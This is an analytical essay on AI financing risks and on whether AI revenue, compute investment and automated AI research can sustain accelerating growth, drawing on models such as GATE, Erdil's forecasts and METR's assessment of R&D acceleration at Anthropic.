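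In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. The Bank was warning about what would happen if those profits didn't arrive, not predicting that they wouldn't.

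### If expectations fell

If companies cut their spending plans after a fall in share prices while their AI sales kept growing, that would be the clearest sign that expectations are driving the spending. In the last week of October, the four cloud companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their results, including a 13% fall at Alphabet. They had just announced plans to spend $232 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in the third. If they spend that much, it will suggest that share prices don't yet control their spending, at least over a few months.

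Two other signs would appear in the accounts. The first is Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute continuing to fall after cheaper long-term capacity replaces the short-term contracts. That would mean the company is buying compute faster than customers can pay for it. The second is a growing share of money coming from suppliers, which would mean ordinary lenders and investors are less willing to provide it.

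A loss of confidence would hurt some companies much more than others, starting with the small computing firms. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell more than 30% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A firm that covers 9% of its purchases from operations can't keep building without lenders. OpenAI would have to cut its spending within months or accept money on much worse terms.

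Alphabet would hardly need to stop investing. In the third quarter its capital spending was $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, so it could have spent about $42 billion without outside money, 18% less than it did. Raising money would be more expensive, because after a 13% fall in its share price it would have to sell 15% more shares to raise the same $85 billion.

Anthropic has the most protection, because investors can't take back what they have already paid. Suppose its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030 and it raised nothing after the November share sale. It would take in about $290 billion, owe about $450 billion for compute and, at the third quarter's rate, spend about $80 billion in cash on other costs, leaving a shortfall of about $240 billion. It had $146.6 billion available in September, including a credit line, and the sale added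 $81.3 billion, so the money would last until late 2030. If revenue fell by a third, it would run out about a year earlier. This estimate leaves out the contracts without fixed amounts, but it also assumes that Anthropic would not use its right to end any of the others.

If expectations fell, compute would also get cheaper, because the data centres would still be there and fewer companies would be bidding for them. A company with cash and few long-term contracts could then train models for less than its rivals had paid, while Anthropic would still be paying the old prices.

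## Testing whether revenue and investment sustain each other

Investors' money can hide a weak reinvestment loop for years, so one way to test the loop is to estimate how fast AI would grow if companies could spend only a share of their revenue. The answer depends mostly on the revenue elasticity, β (beta), the percentage rise in AI revenue that follows a 1% rise in effective compute. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the calculations needed for the same result doubles it.

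### A simple loop

The following model is only an illustration. Revenue rises with effective compute to the power β, AI companies spend a fixed share of revenue on compute, and the price of effective compute falls at a steady rate, h, as chips and algorithms improve:

R = m × C^β

C = s × R ÷ P

Here R is yearly revenue, C is the effective compute that companies buy that year, P is its price, s is the share of revenue they spend on it, and m reflects the size of the market. Revenue grows β times as fast as compute. Compute grows as fast as revenue plus h, because the budget rises with revenue and each dollar buys more. If g is the growth rate of compute, then g = βg + h, which gives

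compute growth = h/(1 − β), and revenue growth = βh/(1 − β)

With h at 30% a year, the results are:

| β | Compute growth | Compute after a year | Revenue growth | Revenue after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 1.5× | 7.5% | 1.1× |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.8× | 30% | 1.35× |
| 0.8 | 150% | 4.5× | 120% | 3.3× |

(The growth rates compound continuously, so 150% means 4.5 times as much after a year, not 2.5 times.)

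As long as β is below 1, the loop between revenue and investment amplifies the growth that comes from falling compute prices, but growth would eventually stop if prices stopped falling. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, total compute grows 37.5% a year when β is 0.2, 60% when β is 0.5, and 150% when β is 0.8. If each generation of models costs three times as much as the last, a company whose budget grows with its revenue needs 15 years to afford the next one when β is 0.2, under four years when β is 0.5, and 11 months when β is 0.8.

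The share s affects the size of the business but not its long-run growth rate. If investors permanently double s and β is 0.5, compute ends up four times as large and revenue twice as large as they would otherwise have been, and both then return to the growth rates in the table.

This return takes time, because this year's revenue mostly pays for next year's compute. Each year's compute growth therefore equals β times the previous year's growth, plus h. For example, outside money might push growth to 150% a year. If spending then only keeps pace with revenue and β is 0.5, growth falls to 105%, 83% and 71% over the next three years and continues toward 60%. Earlier fundraising can therefore keep growth fast for several years.

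If β is exactly 1, growth rises by 30 percentage points every year, from 30% to 60% to 90%. If β is 1.2, growth goes from 30% to 66%, 109% and 161%. Chip factories and power supplies would eventually limit growth, but until then it would accelerate without outside money.

### How weak links stall and restart the loop

A fixed β is the least realistic part of the model, because weak links make β fall as AI produces more of the tasks it can already do. Suppose customers' output was 100 before AI, and AI now does tasks that made up 30% of their costs. σ is 0.5, and customers' other inputs stay fixed. Each doubling of effective compute doubles the output of the automated tasks, and AI companies receive a quarter of the resulting gain. At 32 times the original compute, AI also becomes able to do tasks that made up another 20% of costs, at first twice as productively as the people who did them.

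| Effective compute | Share of original costs in AI's tasks | AI revenue | β over the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 4.4 | – |
| 4 | 30% | 7.3 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 30% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 30% | 9.8 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 50% | 16.0 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 50% | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| 128 | 50% | 22.4 | 0.16 |

Increasing compute fourfold, from 4 to 16, raises revenue by only a third, because customers have plenty of what AI produces and not enough of everything else. The next doubling, to 32, raises revenue by nearly two thirds because AI can now do something new, but β then falls again.

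In the simple loop, a β of 0.14 supports revenue growth of about 5% a year. Compute would still grow by 35% a year, so the doubling needed to reach the new tasks would take about two years, compared with about eight months at a β of 0.72. The stall is therefore a delay, provided that compute prices keep falling and the company keeps buying compute. It could become permanent if managers saw flat revenue and cut the compute budget, or if a company with large fixed commitments ran out of cash while waiting. The example assumes that AI companies always keep a quarter of the gain. If competition pushed prices down as AI's output became plentiful, revenue could fall during a stall, making β negative.

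Revenue jumps more when tasks are bundled. The programmer in the earlier example saved one hour a day when AI only wrote code and eight hours once it could also debug. If employers pay in proportion to the hours saved, revenue from that programmer rises eightfold when AI learns the last task. If one doubling of compute caused this increase, β would be 3 over that doubling. A single year's β is therefore poor evidence of lasting acceleration if it is above 1, or of a failed loop if it is near zero.

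### When the revenue belongs to one company

In the simple loop, prices fall without anyone spending money to lower them. But AI companies spend much of their money on research that makes algorithms more efficient, so higher revenue also makes effective compute cheaper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this effect in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They analyse recursive self-improvement, which usually means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, alongside economic loops. They ask when the two together would make AI's capabilities accelerate with no growth in outside inputs, such as the number of researchers.

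The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. For example, if 1% more compute raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.25%, then 1% more compute raises revenue by 0.5%. If compute grows in proportion to revenue, the strength of the loop is 0.5.

This calculation works for a whole economy, where "output" means GDP, or for a single AI company, where it means revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop is clearly already operating for a single company, and that it may speed up AI without much effect on the wider economy. Unlike the whole economy, a single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, though this advantage shrinks as AI companies take a larger share of the world's chip production.

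Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration requires the sum of three terms to exceed 1:

- AI's own contribution to algorithm research
- the revenue that better AI brings in, spent on training compute and data
- the same revenue, spent on compute for research

Without data, the second term is β. If it were the only term, the condition would be the one in the simple loop, β above 1. The third term lowers the threshold. If better algorithms and more chips raise capability equally, and if AI does none of the research itself, the condition becomes

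β × (1 + return to research × compute's share of research spending) > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1, because efficiency and effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves two thirds for compute. With those figures, β would only have to exceed 0.6. If the return to research were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.75.

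I calculated these thresholds from Cunningham and colleagues' formula, and they are sensitive to inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research term, partly because the economic loops are slower, and leave the full condition for later work. Still, the calculation changes how to read a β of, say, 0.5, which is far below the threshold in the simple loop but may be close to it when revenue funds research.

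They also warn that meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee meeting it later. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However good AI becomes, it can at most halve the total compute needed. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall, as revenue does in the table above. AI might also improve quickly at narrow, easily checked problems, such as making its own code run faster, without getting much better at what customers pay for. The research loop would then speed up while β stayed low, and AI companies would need investors to pay for the extra compute.

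### Data from customers

When people use AI at work, they reveal how the work is done, and an AI company may be able to train on that information. Sales would then help the company improve its future products as well as bring in revenue.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which producing anything also creates data about how to produce it. More data on a task makes machines better at it, so firms automate the task and do more of it, which creates more data. σ and η (eta) determine how far this goes, where η describes how quickly extra data on a task stops helping.

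If σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually take over essentially every task. Weak links therefore help automation in the long run, because when tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, and data on them keeps accumulating. If σ is higher than 1/η, firms can shift towards tasks with plenty of data and neglect the rest. Machines then keep improving at a few tasks, and people may keep the others indefinitely.

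Data also carries over between tasks. Transcripts of customer calls might help AI write e-mails to customers. If chains of such spillovers connect every task to every other, full automation eventually follows, whatever the value of σ. But a closely connected group of tasks can be automated quickly while weak connections delay automation elsewhere. Programming tasks seem to form such a group, since much of the work produces text that machines can check.

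This model takes a very long time to approach its long-run state. Without growth in the stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time instead of by a constant percentage each year. If the share were 40% after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 20% after twenty years and 10% after forty, so each halving would take twice as long as the last. When output also pays for more machines, growth becomes explosive, although wages stagnate.

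For an AI company, the effect on β depends on who can use the data. Farboodi and colleagues find that markets generally gather the wrong mix of data, because firms ignore how their own production benefits everyone else's stock of data. An AI company that could train on its customers' work would gain part of this benefit, and its rivals would not. If customers refused, or if rivals could learn the same things elsewhere, customer use would add little to the company's future revenue. Farboodi and colleagues' model is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much a year of customer use improves a frontier AI model.

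### GATE and investment ahead of revenue

All of these loops spend money after it comes in. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, investment instead responds to what automation will be worth in the future. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and the model has three modules:

- In the AI development module, spending on chips, data centres, hardware research and software research produces effective compute.
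- In the automation module, compute for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute for running the models determines how many "digital workers" do them.
- In the macroeconomic module, people, digital workers, machinery and natural resources produce output, part of which pays for more investment in AI.

Partial automation means that AI does a rising share of a fixed list of tasks, ordered from easy to hard. No more tasks are automated until training compute reaches a threshold, and then the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until AI can do every task. If AI does 10% of tasks at the threshold and full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute, each tenfold increase automates another 18% of tasks. Harder tasks also take more compute each time AI does them. Companies can partly make up for a smaller training run by letting the model run longer on each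 task, but only up to a limit.

The remaining tasks limit output through a CES formula with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. The default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, compared with the 0.2 or 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, so weak links limit output less.

Rapid investment is expensive in GATE. For ordinary machinery and buildings, adding an amount I to an existing stock K costs

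I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

where a sets how quickly costs rise with haste. If a is two years, a 10% expansion within a year costs a tenth more than the usual price, but doubling the stock within a year costs twice as much. Expanding the stock of compute has similar frictions, along with fast depreciation and physical limits on heat.

Users can also switch on three restrictions. One makes research seem less valuable to investors than it is to society, another makes investors unsure whether full automation is possible, and the third prevents people from moving to new tasks.

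Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. With all three restrictions, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. In the default simulation, the recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion and world growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

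The four largest cloud companies are spending close to $750 billion in 2026, about 3% of the investment GATE recommends. Restricting the value of research barely changed that recommendation, and accounting for investors' uncertainty reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little, though they could not identify the main reason for the gap. I think the gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model, because actual investors can't collect most of the value included in it.

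In GATE, a single imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time, so the model contains no AI companies, prices or revenue. The planner will spend heavily for years before AI produces anything, since the eventual gain goes to everyone. A company can do that only while its lenders and shareholders expect to receive enough of the gain. GATE can therefore help show whether early investment could be worthwhile for society, but not whether sales of partial automation would pay for the next model.

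The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the GATE paper and recommended publishing it, objected that σ stays constant even though the way people and AI work together is likely to change as AI improves. He also noted that the model adds no new tasks, and he called some of its assumptions about the cost of rapid expansion and of running models controversial. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed it, argued that GATE in effect ignores AI that is much better or faster than people. Even its most aggressive preset produced slower progress than he considers most likely.

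On a podcast, Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They also criticised the use of a single σ for every pair of tasks, which makes trimming a hedge and driving a bus as substitutable as any other pair, and said the link between compute and automation seemed arbitrary. Of these criticisms, the last matters most for the reinvestment loop, because that link determines when β recovers. If automating the next 18% of tasks took a thousandfold increase in compute instead of a tenfold one, a company relying on revenue might not reach that level of compute.

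### Erdil's forecast and revenue since

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (April 2025) used revenue to forecast when AI could do all remote work. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and asked when AI revenue would reach that level. He used Nvidia's sales to measure AI revenue because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes quarterly accounts and sells to many kinds of buyers.

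If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil observed that since early 2023 it had grown roughly in a straight line, by about $20 billion in annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He thought an intermediate path most likely, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled, so that revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 20 years. His main precedent was the internet, whose companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

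Revenue has since grown much faster than the straight line. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Annualized revenue rose by about $235 billion over those four quarters, or $59 billion a quarter, three times the pace Erdil observed. Revenue would also have more than doubled in a year on his path without a slowdown.

If Nvidia's revenue kept doubling at the same pace from the latest quarter, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. If growth fell by 30% with each doubling, it would get there in about 2043, and if growth halved with each doubling, in the 2080s. A year and a half of surprisingly fast growth has therefore ruled out the slowest near-term path without bringing the intermediate forecast much closer. Growth also shows signs of slowing. Revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter, but the company expects about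 $130 billion in the next one, a rise of only 12%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Nvidia's sales are also an awkward measure of whether automation pays. They show what AI and cloud companies spend on chips, partly with investors' money. That spending is the investment half of the loop, so strong chip sales can't show that customers' payments cover it.

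The revenue of AI companies is a better test, and its growth has slowed irregularly. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that fast-growing software companies usually lose a third to a half of their growth rate with each doubling of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was eight and a half times its level in the last quarter of 2025, or about three doublings. Even with Erdil's milder 30% slowdown, quarterly growth should have dropped from nearly 50% to about 14%. Instead, it rose to 144% and then fell to 47%. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was roughly flat for two months in the autumn. This pattern is closer to the spurts and stalls that come from new abilities and competition than to a smooth decline.

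Erdil expects growth to accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy, because better AI also needs more chips and data, which automating a few occupations can't provide. He noted that the AI industry's revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, despite large improvements in the models. It was about $10,000 a year for computing equal to one H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the time.

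Revenue and investment can sustain each other even if revenue per chip is flat, since revenue that grows as fast as the number of chips can keep paying for more of them. But flat revenue per chip implies a β below 1, because better algorithms made each chip more productive over the same period, yet revenue grew no faster than the number of chips.

### Estimating β

A rough estimate of β is the growth in log revenue divided by the growth in log effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect the necessary figures. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold. Most estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms fall between threefold and tenfold. With a threefold gain, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and β is 0.48. With a tenfold gain, it grows 33-fold and β is 0.31.

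These values fit the simple loop fairly well. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms corresponds to an h of 110%, much higher than the 30% in the illustration. With β at 0.5, revenue in the loop then triples every year. So the growth seen so far doesn't require a β above 1 and isn't a sign of acceleration. It also doesn't prove that customers could have paid for that growth, because investors supplied much of the money.

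A company's compute budget gives another clue about β. A company maximizing this year's profit would buy compute until another dollar of it brought in only one more dollar of revenue. In the simple loop, it would then spend a share β of its revenue on compute. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third. These shares probably overstate β, because Anthropic was also buying compute for future models and paying high prices at short notice.

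The greatest difficulty is that compute raises revenue and revenue also buys compute. Suppose the true β is 0.2 and h is 30%, but demand would also grow by 30% a year without any more compute, because firms are learning to use the AI they already have. Compute then grows by 75% a year and revenue by 45%. An analyst who divided revenue growth by compute growth would estimate β at 0.6, and would greatly overestimate how much further spending would raise revenue once firms had finished learning.

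A shortage of compute, such as Anthropic's in 2026, can have a similar effect. During the shortage, extra compute raises sales almost at once, so β looks close to 1. Once capacity catches up with demand, more compute raises sales only if it leads to a better product or a lower price. A company-level estimate can also include sales won from rivals. If Anthropic's revenue rises partly because customers leave OpenAI, Anthropic's β is high while the industry's may be low, and the other companies can't all expect the same return.

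The data are also poor. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for training or how quickly their algorithms improve, and outsiders' estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. Revenue often arrives months after the compute that made it possible. With only a few companies and a few generations of models, one unusually successful product can change the result.

In the weak-link table, β averages 0.39 between the first row and the last, but it ranges from 0.14 to 0.72 over single doublings. An investor who used even an accurate average just before a stall would overestimate the next year's revenue growth several times over.

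The most useful evidence would come from changes in compute that are unrelated to demand, such as when a late power connection delays a data centre and leaves a company with less compute than it planned. Comparing the company's later revenue with its forecasts, and with the revenue of companies whose data centres opened on time, would help to separate the effect of compute from that of growing demand. The companies could do this with internal records, and could also test how much more customers buy when they get a better model at the same price. The results would need to cover at least two generations of models and distinguish new abilities from extra capacity to serve customers, since only new abilities can raise β again once customers have as much of the existing ones as they can use.

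## Allowing for AI companies automating their own research

An AI company can also use its models on its own research, and no customer has to pay for the result. If a model halves the time it takes to find a better training method, the next model arrives sooner even if sales stay flat. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how this kind of recursive self-improvement could become a runaway feedback loop.

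In the simple loop between revenue and investment, automating AI research raises h, the rate at which effective compute gets cheaper. With β at 0.5, doubling h from 30% to 60% a year also doubles revenue growth from 30% to 60%. Even on a flat budget, a company's effective compute would grow 60% a year instead of 30%. Partial automation can therefore speed up AI progress before it brings in any revenue, unless the parts of research that AI can't do hold the rest back.

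### Plentiful ideas, scarce experiments

AI research needs ideas, code to test them, and experiments that run on expensive chips. Suppose a team has enough chips for 20 experiments a month, and AI raises its supply of coded ideas from 20 a month to 200. The team still runs 20 experiments, so it gains only if it can pick out the better ideas. Suppose also that the average idea makes algorithms 1% more efficient, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With perfect judgement, the team would pick 20 ideas with an average gain of about 2.75%. If its guesses correlated 0.5 with the true gains, the average would be about 1.9%. With no judgement, it would stay at 1%.

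Researchers can also save compute by trying an idea on a small model first. This works badly for ideas that help only in large models, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses what this means for automated researchers with small budgets for experiments.

The better these methods work, the higher σ is between thinking (the work of researchers and AI) and compute. The table shows how much research effort grows if thinking and compute start out equally important and only thinking increases.

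| σ between thinking and compute | Thinking rises 10× | Thinking rises 100× |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |

The last value comes from an attempt to estimate σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. For each 1% fall in its relative price, the companies raised their research compute per employee by about 2.6%, which suggests that compute and thinking can easily replace each other.

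A second calculation with the same data gave the opposite answer. It counted experiments close in size to the company's largest model. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper, and the companies paid the higher cost instead of using more staff and running fewer experiments. The calculation estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the economic model, so the estimate amounts to zero, meaning that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

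Neither estimate is reliable. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so the calculation assumed it was a fixed multiple of training compute, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which could push the second estimate towards zero. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are guesses. Companies may also have bought chips for other reasons, such as deals with cloud companies that invested in them. The data can't settle whether σ is above 1, in which case automated research could keep speeding itself up, or below 1, in which case it would hit a ceiling.

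### How progress in one field speeds up others

Better algorithms also help people design chips, and better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers to work on algorithms. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model growth when innovation in one sector speeds up innovation in others. In their model, growth accelerates if these links are strong enough together, even if no sector could sustain acceleration alone.

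A simplified version with two sectors shows how the condition works. The supply of AI researchers grows with the efficiency of both algorithms and chips. In each sector, AI does a share f of the research tasks, and 1% more research effort eventually makes the technology r% more efficient. If tasks combine with a σ of 1, then 1% more AI researchers raise research effort by f%, and growth accelerates when

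(r × f for algorithms) + (r × f for chips) > 1

Suppose r is 1 for algorithms and 2 for chips. Then automating algorithm research alone can't push the sum above 1, even if AI does all of it. Automating chip research alone pushes the sum above 1 once AI does more than half of it. If AI works in both fields, it needs to do just over a third of the tasks in each. That share would be lower still if growing output also paid for more chips. Automating a modest part of research in many fields can therefore do more than automating all of it in one.

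Davidson and his co-authors ignore bottlenecks, and so does the example. With a σ of 0.5 between research tasks, AI that did a third of them could at most multiply research effort by 2.25, even if everyone it replaced moved to the remaining tasks. Better algorithms and chips together would then make AI labour at most about 11 times as plentiful as it would otherwise have been. That would be an enormous gain for an AI company, but it would stop growing unless AI took over more tasks. The example also assumes that chip designs become usable chips at once, although factories have to produce them.

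Another model, from Tadepalli's (2026) *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out chip progress and tests whether acceleration could sustain itself with fixed compute and fixed human labour. It distinguishes AI becoming able to do more research tasks from AI doing its existing tasks with less compute. Both kinds of progress have to be fast, because neither makes up for a lack of the other. In simulations based on recent trends, acceleration sustained itself 49% of the time. New abilities were probably arriving fast enough, but efficiency gains were borderline and accounted for 45% of the uncertainty. The near-even result mostly reflects how little outsiders know about the companies' algorithms.

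### Code written and progress made

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much this might raise research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that they now divide their time sensibly. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work, their output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times.

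The answer barely changes with σ, because the eightfold rise already reflects how researchers spend their time. If coding and other work are strong complements, AI must have made coding extremely fast and researchers moved most of their time to other work. If σ were below 0.5, coding would have to be at least 23 times as fast. Kwa finds that implausible, so he thinks σ inside a researcher's job is above 0.5.

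This code may be worth less per line than the old code. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very rough. METR's Nate Rush objected that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and that about half of the code might have very little value. The table applies both corrections and gives the resulting estimates of AI progress.

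| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researchers' output | Speed of algorithm research | Gain in overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 39% |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× | 25% |
| 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code nearly worthless | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 15% |

The fourth column holds compute fixed and uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Kwa, in which research speed is researchers' output to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. The last column assumes that half of past progress came from algorithms and the rest from growing training compute. An eightfold rise in code then speeds up AI progress by 15% to 39%, though the true gain would be larger if AI also helped with work other than code.

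Other internal figures need the same caution. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI did 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about sudden change, warns that delegating a task, automating it and making faster progress are different things. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the loosely defined work between tasks, which would remain the bottleneck.

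### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on progress itself comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

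METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

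METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If algorithms used to supply half of progress and growing compute the other half, and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

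Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as thinking. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, thinking has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much thinking. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive with internal models, which seems to match. But this is weak support, since developers in METR's trials misjudged much smaller effects. In May, METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

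METR's result does narrow the compute debate. If thinking and compute matter equally, no amount of extra thinking can double research effort unless σ is above 0.5, and multiplying it by 2.5 requires a σ above about 0.57. The lowest estimates of σ are therefore hard to reconcile with a doubling caused mostly by AI. Tom Davidson, one of the four researchers behind the growth model, draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He writes that the finding rules out strong bottlenecks, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always thought more plausible. He now considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research, more likely than before but far from certain.

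The argument depends on a doubling that few outsiders can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the analysis behind this judgement is also missing. It adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, and that the case for a lasting change of pace depends on unreleased models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 rather than 2. At that speed, the lower bound on σ would also fall.

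Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, while its private report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. The Anthropic and METR estimates share data, so they are less independent than they look.

### Abilities that machines can't check

Faster benchmark progress helps pay for the next model only if it also produces something customers want. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where machines can check answers and AI companies can therefore train models by trial and error. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

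*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included some research tasks that call for judgement. Results on these tasks were much less impressive than those for coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the example of the 200 ideas, this kind of judgement determines how much a team gains from having more ideas.

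In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated research won't produce general ability unless companies use AI widely in the real world. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise. The internet holds an enormous record of programming work, but for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. More efficient learning can't help where no data exist. Simulations can't supply the data either, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation resembled work they had never done. For some work, the right answer also depends on what customers choose, which nobody knows in advance.

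His clearest evidence comes from a well-known coding benchmark, where the projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI solutions that passed automatic grading. An isolated research system could also raise its scores without becoming more useful. The insurer's software might quickly get better at writing code but learn little about disputed accidents until claims handlers used it on them.

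Others expect better research to solve this problem. Automated researchers might find ways for AI to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, so the firms that use it would need to supply far less data. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without varied real problems to test it on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of the people Reed credits with the deployment argument, has since moved away from it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects automated research to produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Davidson also thinks a lack of data would not stop the loop.

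Reed's argument is more convincing about the next few years than about what is possible in principle. So far, the measured acceleration is greatest in work that machines can check, as his argument predicts. But AI companies already have many customers, so they are not the isolated laboratories he describes. A better test would be whether scores on judgement tasks start to rise faster as AI does more of the research. If they don't, faster research will mostly improve products for programmers, who already pay the most.

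### What the research loop still needs money for

Experiments, training runs and automated researchers all use chips. A company that stopped paying for compute would lose its automated researchers as well as its ability to run experiments. Compute used for research also can't serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. During a chip shortage, moving $1 billion of compute from customers to research could therefore cost it several billion dollars in sales.

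The research and revenue loops together can also make progress accelerate when neither would alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, with a return to research of 1, β had to exceed 0.6 when AI did none of the research. If AI did all the researchers' work and σ between thinking and compute were 1, β would have to exceed only 0.4, which is within the range estimated from recent revenue and compute. With no extra revenue, the return to research would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, because thinking makes up only a third of the research. A σ below 1 would make acceleration harder in both cases.

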